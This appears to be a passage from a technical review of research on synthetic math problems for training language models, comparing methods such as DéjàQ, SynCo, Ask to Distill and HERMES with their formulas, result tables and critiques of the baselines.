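They also tested how wrong solutions affect the student. With at least 256,000 examples, having up to 20% wrong solutions reduced the student's performance little or not at all. In another test they paired correct solutions with unrelated problems, and the student still did well when 40% of the pairs were mismatched. A student can apparently learn a good deal from well-written solutions even when many of them don't match their problems.

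### Long solutions change the comparison

The number of distinct problems seems to matter less when student models train on long solutions in which the teacher model tries approaches and checks its work, as newer ones often do. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, sampled 128 solutions to each of 500 problems, 4 solutions to each of 16,000, and several combinations in between, and kept only the correct solutions. For four base models, average accuracy on five mathematics tests was nearly the same whichever combination they trained on.

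They suggest that a student of this kind mostly learns how to work through a problem, using mathematics it already knows. In support, they report that students improve even when they train only on problems they could already solve. This would also explain the contrast with Toshniwal and colleagues, whose short solutions, around 200 tokens long, could teach less about how to search for an approach. Their dataset was also at least four times larger, and Guo and colleagues found an advantage for distinct problems only at large budgets.

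Other experiments with long solutions give mixed results. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) reports that 10 problems with five solutions each worked about as well as 50 problems with one, but 50 examples are too few to say much about larger datasets. *OpenThoughts* (2025) compares one, four and sixteen solutions per problem in sets of 31,600 examples. For mathematics, four worked best, sixteen came second and one came last, even though new problems were plentiful. This is a more direct test of synthetic data, because the mathematics problems were machine-written ones from OpenMathInstruct-2.

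*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) favours distinct problems. Its researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on seven datasets of mathematics and code, which ranged from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples, with solutions from DeepSeek-R1. They then fitted

$$z = a \log_2 x + b \log_2 y + c$$

where $z$ is the average accuracy, $x$ the number of distinct problems and $y$ the number of solutions per problem. The estimates were 4.831 for $a$ and 2.635 for $b$.

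Each coefficient depends partly on how widely its quantity varied among the seven datasets, because the researchers first rescaled both logarithms to have the same spread. The coefficients therefore can't be read as points gained per doubling. Seven data points are also few for a formula with three constants, and the first four datasets had only one solution per problem. Adding solutions still helped in the last step, raising accuracy on AIME 2025 from 41.3% to 49.3% while the number of problems stayed about the same.

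The best split may also change during training. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on models from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes adjusting the ratio of new problems to extra solutions at each stage within a fixed compute budget. The developers set the ratio based on the model's current weaknesses and sample more solutions where the model's own solutions vary least. They give no figures for the ratios or the gains.

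The number of passes through the data is also part of the budget. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fixed the number of training updates and varied how often the student model saw each example. Olmo3-7B scored 39.2% on AIME 2025 after 16 passes through 3,200 examples, and 22.3% after one pass through 51,200. The student models finished 24% of their solutions within the length limit after one pass and 89% after 32 passes, so learning to reach an answer accounted for much of the gain.

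Chan and colleagues made three passes through every dataset, Toshniwal and colleagues four, and Guo and colleagues eight in their main experiments. With a fixed number of passes, a larger dataset also means more training. This is another reason evolved problems looked better before Guo and colleagues matched the totals. Matching them removes that advantage but doesn't show whether three or eight passes would be best for either kind of data.

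## Generating problems to suit the solver during training

Most of the projects described so far finished writing their problems before the student's training began. That works for supervised fine-tuning, where a student can learn from a good solution to almost any problem. Reinforcement learning depends on problems that have reliable answers and that the student solves only some of the time. A problem that suits the student at the start of training may soon be too easy, so several recent projects write or choose problems to match the student's current ability.

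### How much a right-or-wrong reward can teach

Suppose a student solves a problem with probability $p$ and earns a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training subtracts the average reward, $p$, from each reward and makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely. A right attempt therefore has a weight of $1-p$, and a wrong one has a weight of $-p$.

Let $g_+$ be the average change to the student's parameters that would make a right attempt more likely, and $g_-$ the same for a wrong attempt. Right attempts occur with probability $p$ and wrong ones with probability $1-p$, so the average update is

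$$p(1-p)\,g_+ \;-\; (1-p)\,p\,g_- \;=\; p(1-p)\,(g_+ - g_-)$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is known as the problem's *learnability*. It peaks at 0.25 when the success rate $p$ is 50%, and falls to 0.09 at 90% or 10% and to about 0.01 at 99%. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ on average over many attempts. This leaves a factor of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which also peaks at a success rate of 50% but falls more slowly, from 0.5 there to 0.3 at 90%.

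In practice, the student makes only a few attempts at each problem. If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the problem teaches nothing. (The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The chance of this happening is

$$p^8 + (1-p)^8$$

This is less than 1% for a problem the student solves half the time, 43% for one it solves 90% of the time, and 92% for one it solves 99% of the time.

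Learnability doesn't measure whether the skill a problem teaches is useful elsewhere or whether the reference answer is correct. If the reference is a wrong answer that the student gives half the time, the problem gets the highest possible score.

### DéjàQ: an archive that changes with the student

*DÉJÀQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) uses learnability to maintain an archive of training problems. The archive is divided into eight settings, such as economic, environmental and scientific. It starts with problems from GSM-Symbolic, a set of GSM8K-based templates whose names and numbers a program can change.

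The student also serves as the problem generator. It takes a problem with a high score and rewrites it for a setting whose current problems score low. Then it attempts the new problem $K$ times, and the score is

$$\hat l = \frac{K}{K-1}\;\hat p\,(1-\hat p)$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of right answers. The fraction in front corrects a bias, since $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ is on average too small by a factor of $(K-1)/K$. Three right answers in six attempts give a score of 0.30. The new problem enters the archive only if it outscores the one it would replace. Meanwhile the same model trains on problems from the archive, with a preference for high scores and recent additions. Stored scores shrink over time, and the system updates them whenever the student attempts the problem again.

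The generator can change a problem's context or its structure. In one example, a fog bank takes 256 minutes to cover every 9 miles of a city 72 miles across, so covering the whole city takes 8 × 256 = 2,048 minutes.

- The *setting mutator* changes the context. The fog now belongs to a scientific experiment and crosses a field measured in kilometres, and the answer is still 2,048.
- The *distractor mutator* inserts an irrelevant sentence about fog creeping over the rooftops, which also leaves the answer unchanged.
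- The *symbolic mutator* changes the mathematics, and the generator has to work out a new answer. The fog now starts at 64 miles per 256 minutes and slows "uniformly" to half that speed by the far edge of the city.

The recorded answer to the last version, 384 minutes, is correct if the speed falls steadily over time, because the average speed is then three quarters of the starting speed. If the speed falls steadily with distance, the fog takes about 399 minutes. A student that chose the second reading would get no reward, even though its work was sound.

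Röpke and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in four ways. One baseline drew GSM-Symbolic problems at random. Another kept the archive and its learnability scores but refilled it only with problems from the templates. One version of DéjàQ used only the setting mutator, and the other used all three mutators. P1 and P2 are harder versions of the GSM-Symbolic test, with one or two added clauses. GPT-5 wrote the unusual problems in the last column.

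| Training problems | GSM-Symbolic | P1 | P2 | MATH sample | Unusual problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 77.4% | 62.6% | 68.0% | 86.6% |
| Templates at random | 85.4% | 63.4% | 51.6% | 62.6% | 81.6% |
| Templates chosen by learnability | 87.6% | 64.2% | 46.4% | 63.2% | 79.6% |
| DéjàQ, setting only | 94.1% | 84.1% | 64.4% | 67.4% | 86.6% |
| DéjàQ, all mutators | 94.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% | 69.6% | 89.0% |

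DéjàQ with all mutators beats random templates by 20.3 points on P1, mostly because training on the templates made the student worse. Compared with the untrained student, the student trained with DéjàQ scores 6.3 points higher on P1 and 2.9 higher on P2. Its gain of 1.6 points on the MATH sample is well within the margin of error of about 4 points. Choosing templates by learnability didn't help, so the benefit seems to come from the rewriting rather than the selection.

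Neither baseline includes human-written problems of suitable difficulty. The student already solved 88% of the GSM-Symbolic test, so it had little left to learn from the templates. MATH's training problems would have been a natural control, since the student failed about a third of the MATH sample. The experiment shows that changing easy problems is better than repeating them, but it doesn't show that a team that already has harder problems would need to generate new ones.

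Wrong answers are the biggest weakness. In a test that kept the model fixed for 100 rounds of changes, GPT-5-mini classified 22% of the untrained student's problems as invalid with only the setting mutator and 44% with all three mutators. After training, the rates were 36% and 37%. Röpke and colleagues expected invalid problems to score low and drop out of the archive. Invalid problems did tend to score lower with the untrained student, but after training, high-scoring problems were more likely to be invalid. A stronger student solves most valid problems every time, so a growing share of the problems on which its answers still vary are invalid.

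Repetition and drift were less serious issues. The system rejects new versions whose wording is too close to the original, avoids problems that have already been changed many times, and regularly adds fresh seeds to the archive. During development, smaller models sometimes rewrote problems in Spanish or a mixture of Spanish and English. The mathematics was still valid, but the change of language did not improve scores on English tests.

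### SynCo: training the generator as well

DéjàQ rewards the student only for solving problems, so the student gets no direct training in writing them. *SynCo* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of Qwen3-8B, one as the generator and one as the student.

The generator receives a report on recent problems, the student's results and the reasons for any rejections. It then writes a new problem with a solution, a final answer and an estimate of the difficulty. Automatic checks look for missing information, inconsistent answers and repetition, and a separate check solves the problem independently. A problem that fails costs the generator 0.5 points. The student makes four attempts at each problem that passes, and the generator's reward is

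$$r = G(\text{quality})\; G(\text{reliability})\; T(\mu), \qquad T(\mu) = 2\min(\mu,\, 1-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the student's success rate. $G$ turns a score of 0.5 or less into 0 and rises in a straight line to 1 for a perfect score. If quality and reliability are both 0.9, each contributes a factor of 0.8. The generator then earns 0.64 if the student is right twice, 0.32 if it is right once or three times, and nothing if it is always right or always wrong. The reward in *Agentic Proposing*, by contrast, is highest for problems that the test solver only rarely manages.

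In the main control run, the generator still sees the reports but doesn't learn. Yang and colleagues also trained the student by reinforcement learning on 2,940 problems from each of three published synthetic datasets, the same number SynCo used. The average covers eight tests.

| Training problems | MATH sample | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 73.3% | 66.7% | 72.36% |
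| OpenMathInstruct-2 | 86.4% | 70.0% | 56.7% | 73.14% |
| MetaMathQA | 84.0% | 70.0% | 66.7% | 73.65% |
| ScaleQuest | 84.0% | 76.7% | 66.7% | 74.96% |
| SynCo, generator fixed | 85.6% | 76.7% | 66.7% | 75.85% |
| SynCo | 87.8% | 83.3% | 73.3% | 78.72% |

Training the generator added 2.9 points to the average. More than half of this gain comes from four AIME problems, two in each year, because the average gives a 30-problem test the same weight as one with more than a thousand. On the other six tests, the gain averages 1.6 points. A smaller student, Qwen3-4B, averaged 70.1% without training, 73.7% with the fixed generator and 75.2% with SynCo, the same order as for the larger student.

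The comparison also lacks human-written problems of suitable difficulty. The published datasets were a poor fit for this student. When tested before training, Qwen3-8B gave a mixture of right and wrong answers on only 4.1% of MetaMathQA's problems, compared with 9.4% for OpenMathInstruct-2, 10.9% for ScaleQuest and 22.8% for SynCo. Competition problems that the student solved about half the time would have been a much stronger baseline.

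Even SynCo's generator rarely produced problems of useful difficulty. Of its 2,940 problems, the student solved 50.0% on all four attempts and 33.8% on none. Only the remaining 16.2%, which it solved on some attempts but not others, could teach it anything. This useful share fell from 31.3% in the first tenth of training to 9.5% in the last, as more problems became too easy. Measured novelty rose over the same period, so the problems didn't become more repetitive. The generator's own difficulty estimates were little help in finding useful problems. Of the problems it labelled learnable, 16.8% gave mixed results, compared with 16.0% of those it labelled hard or too hard.

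Training the generator raised the share of useful problems only slightly, from 13.7% to 14.5%, or about one extra useful problem in every four batches of 32. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain came from matching difficulty to the solver more closely. The trained generator's problems may have been more useful in some other way.

Many of the problems the student never solved may also have wrong reference answers. The generator that wrote the answers started as a copy of the student, so it had no obvious advantage on hard problems. Yang and colleagues' checks could miss a mistake the model tends to repeat.

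### Ask to Distill: useful questions without answers

In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own solution, and a teacher model gives probabilities for each next token along the way. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, which requires no reference answer. Because the student can learn as much from a wrong attempt as from a right one, its success rate no longer measures a problem's value, and the problem generator needs a different goal.

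Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask to Distill*, reward the generator for finding questions on which the teacher and student disagree in ways the student can learn from. Each token in the student's solution receives the score

$$s_t = \min\!\left(\frac{\delta_t}{\delta_{\text{ref}}},\, 1\right)\omega_t$$

Here $\delta_t$ measures how much the two models' preferences differ among the tokens that are likely under either model, and $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference level. The other factor, $\omega_t$, is the total probability that the teacher gives to the student's leading candidates. If the disagreement is half the reference level and $\omega_t$ is 80%, the score is 0.4. If the disagreement is very large but $\omega_t$ is only 10%, the score is 0.1. The method adjusts only the student's leading candidates, so it can't directly teach the student a token that isn't among them.

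The question's reward combines these scores:

$$R = \frac{P_{\text{len}}\,P_{\text{div}}}{L^{\alpha}} \sum_{t=1}^{L} s_t$$

where $L$ is the length of the student's solution and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. A simple sum would favour questions with long solutions. With $\alpha = 0.5$, doubling the length at the same average score raises this part of the reward by only 41%, and $P_{\text{len}}$ subtracts a further penalty for length. $P_{\text{div}}$ lowers the reward when many questions in the same batch have similar wording, since the generator could otherwise repeat one successful type.

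The generator starts as a copy of the student. While the generator trains, the teacher and the student used for scoring stay fixed. Sun and colleagues then collect the generator's questions, remove faulty and repeated ones, and train the original student on the rest. Unlike DéjàQ and SynCo, this method fits the questions to the student as it was before training.

The experiments tested three student-teacher pairs on six sets of competition problems, with three training runs for each result. The human-written questions came from DAPO-17k-Math, a collection of about 17,000 problems. One baseline used only the 20% of these questions on which the teacher and student disagreed most. R-Zero is an earlier method that trains a generator to challenge a solver.

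| Questions | Qwen3-1.7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 38.8% | 58.1% |
| Student's own, generator untrained | 41.1% | 48.2% | 60.8% |
| Evolved from seeds | 42.1% | 49.8% | 62.7% |
| R-Zero | 42.3% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| Human-written | 43.0% | 50.5% | 62.9% |
| Human-written, most disagreement | 44.1% | 48.6% | 62.3% |
| Ask to Distill | 46.2% | 51.6% | 64.5% |
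| Teacher's own score | 48.4% | 51.7% | 66.0% |

This is much stronger evidence than the previous two experiments provide, because the baseline is human-written, competition-level problems. Ask to Distill beats that baseline by 3.2, 1.1 and 1.6 points, while evolved questions and R-Zero do slightly worse than it with every student. However, most of the improvement comes from distillation itself, since even questions from the untrained generator raised Qwen3-1.7B's score by 15.4 points.

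A fairer baseline would use the full scoring rule to select human-written questions. Sun and colleagues tried something similar with Qwen3-1.7B, sorting DAPO questions into five groups by average token score. Training on the lowest group gave 41.1%, the second highest 43.5% and the highest 43.1%. All five runs had the same limit on training tokens, which may not have applied in the main experiment. Still, the results suggest that selection alone recovers only a small part of the advantage.

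The controls on the reward seem necessary. Removing the length penalty, the diversity factor or $\omega_t$ lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter student's accuracy by 2.1 to 6.6 points on each of three years of AIME. Filters also had to remove generated questions that lacked necessary information, gave away the answer or referred to a missing figure. A question with no valid answer could still score well if the two models disagreed about how to handle it.

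Updating the generator for the improved student brought little benefit. In a programming experiment with a Qwen3-4B student, the first round raised the average score from 29.0% to 40.5%. The second and third rounds reached 40.8% and 41.0%, the best scores observed in each round.

### Choosing seeds by the student's uncertainty

A team can also keep an ordinary generator and change only the seeds it receives. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (Kessler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) does this for supervised fine-tuning. In each round, the student answers the seed problems, and each seed's score is the usual fine-tuning loss on the student's own answer, averaged over its tokens. The loss is 0.05 if the student gives each token a probability of 95%, and 0.22 if it gives each one 80%. GPT-4o then writes a new problem and solution for each of the 1,000 seeds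 with the highest loss. The student restarts from its original parameters, trains on all the synthetic data so far, and scores the seeds again. The student doesn't need to solve a seed half the time, because GPT-4o supplies a full solution to each new problem.

The baseline used the same generator with randomly chosen seeds. Kessler and colleagues tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the three easiest levels of MATH, and two Qwen students on a logic test and the Game of 24. Random selection needed between 33% and 100% more examples to match the best selection method on each task. Selecting for high loss worked best overall. With 10,000 examples, it led to scores of 80.6% on GSM8K and 56.1% on the MATH levels.

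Choosing seeds that the student answered wrongly did worse than random choice on GSM8K but worked well on the other three tasks. Choosing them by a reward model's scores for the quality of the student's answers did worse than random choice on the Game of 24, probably because the model gave long answers higher scores. Having GPT-4o judge the answers worked fairly well but needed many more teacher tokens, which a team could use to generate extra problems instead.

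A batch of high-loss seeds leads to a batch of high-loss problems, but the loss of an individual seed is a poor predictor of the loss of the problem made from it. Kessler and colleagues assume that the teacher's answers are correct for the two math datasets and the logic test. GPT-4o solves 94.9% of GSM8K and 91.8% of the MATH levels, but it may do worse on problems modelled on difficult seeds.

The seeds for GSM8K and MATH are human-written problems, and with 1,000 examples Kessler and colleagues also trained on these original problems with new solutions. They didn't test whether choosing more human-written problems by loss would work as well as writing new ones, so the saving of 33% to 100% applies only to synthetic data.

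### Filling sparse regions

*Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks* (Jayaraman, Fokoue and colleagues, 2026) looks for gaps in the data a student has already trained on. It uses the student's embeddings to place MetaMathQA's examples on a two- or three-dimensional map, then divides the map into cells. A typical cell for one of the students holds 30 to 50 examples. Cells with fewer than about 10 count as sparse, except for empty areas around the edge of the map.

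The method picks two examples from opposite sides of a sparse cell and averages their embeddings. The student turns this average back into text by following an instruction to copy its input. The result may be only a rough sketch, so Mistral-Large uses it and the two original examples to write a proper problem and solution.

The baseline gave Mistral-Large one randomly chosen example at a time. Each score comes from supervised fine-tuning on 500 or 4,500 new problems.

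| Student and test | Before | 500, random | 500, sparse | 4,500, random | 4,500, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3 8B Code, GSM8K | 55.0% | 76.1% | 78.2% | 77.3% | 79.0% |
| Granite 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 74.0% | 78.6% | 82.4% | 78.5% | 81.0% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 35.4% | 35.4% | 62.0% | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Granite 3 8B Code, MATH | 18.0% | 22.5% | 24.9% | 24.0% | 28.2% |
| Granite 3.1 8B, MATH | 20.0% | 28.0% | 34.2% | 35.7% | 36.1% |
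| Mistral-7B, MATH | 11.0% | 21.4% | 24.4% | 22.9% | 24.8% |

With 4,500 problems, seeds from sparse regions gave scores 0.4 to 4.2 points higher than random seeds. The largest gap, 26.6 points for Mistral-7B on GSM8K with 500 problems, is hard to trust because the random-seed score is identical to the score before training. Training may have had no effect, or someone may have copied the wrong number. Random seeds scored higher in one comparison, with 1,000 problems for Granite 3.1 on MATH (35.7% against 32.1%).

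Each problem from a sparse region combines two examples, while each baseline problem comes from one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of filling gaps. Topic mining gives some reason to expect that combining examples helps in itself, and a run with random pairs would have separated the two effects. The comparison also lacks a baseline of human-written problems, and MetaMathQA's examples are largely machine-written.

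Jayaraman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between the number of examples in a region and the student's accuracy there. This is a reason to look at sparse regions, but it doesn't prove that a shortage of examples causes the errors. Unusual problems may simply be harder, and a generator that targets them may also produce odd ones of little use elsewhere.

### Hermes: joining problems with known answers

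The methods that change a problem's mathematics have to rely on a model for the new answer. *HERMES* (Li, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by joining seed problems whose answers are already known. Its main aim is to teach a student model to divide its work among several copies of itself, and the joined problems are meant to reward that.

*Splitting* combines independent problems into one. In the paper's example, *m* is the result of starting with 1990 and, 100 times over, squaring the number, adding 1 and summing the digits. The sequence runs 20, 5, 8, 11 and then repeats 5, 8, 11, so *m* is 11. A second problem defines *p* as the number of four-digit numbers whose digits add up to 12, which is 342. The new problem asks for the remainder when *m* + *p* is divided by 1,000. A program can compute the answer, 353, from the two known answers.

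*Chaining* makes one part depend on another. In a chained version of this pair, the student could have to count the four-digit numbers whose digits add up to *m* + 1. The student would have to find *m* first, but the answer would still be 342. Other synthetic problems contain an intermediate result that may be wrong, and the student has to check it.

Joining problems is also a simple way to adjust difficulty. If a student solves each of two independent parts 70% of the time, it solves both 49% of the time, which is close to the ideal for learning. Six parts, each solved 90% of the time, give 53%. But a mistake in one of the six loses the reward for the whole solution, so training also discourages the five parts that the student got right.

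Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 5,239 competition problems from AceReason, an existing collection. They then added 500 synthetic problems or 500 paraphrases. They tested the model on 238 AIME and HMMT problems, where it could pass work to copies of itself. The staged schedule starts with detailed guidance on how to delegate and gradually allows more freedom, while the mixed schedule alternates the two throughout. Each result is the average of three training runs, followed by the standard deviation.

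| Schedule | Problems added | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Staged | None | 46.3% ± 1.9 |
| Staged | 500 paraphrases | 45.6% ± 1.2 |
| Staged | 500 synthetic | 47.3% ± 1.3 |
| Mixed | None | 46.1% ± 0.8 |
| Mixed | 500 synthetic | 45.3% ± 1.8 |

The synthetic problems raised accuracy by 1.0 point under one schedule and lowered it by 0.8 points under the other. Both differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so there is no clear evidence that the synthetic problems helped. When the student worked alone, the problems made almost no difference under either schedule.

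This baseline does include human-written problems of suitable difficulty. Li and colleagues train only on groups that contain both right and wrong attempts, so every human-written problem that contributes to training is one the student sometimes solves. The synthetic problems had to improve on more than 5,000 candidates of this kind, which is much harder than improving on the grade-school templates in DéjàQ or the poorly matched datasets in SynCo. The synthetic problems also made up less than a tenth of the training problems, so a small benefit would be difficult to detect.
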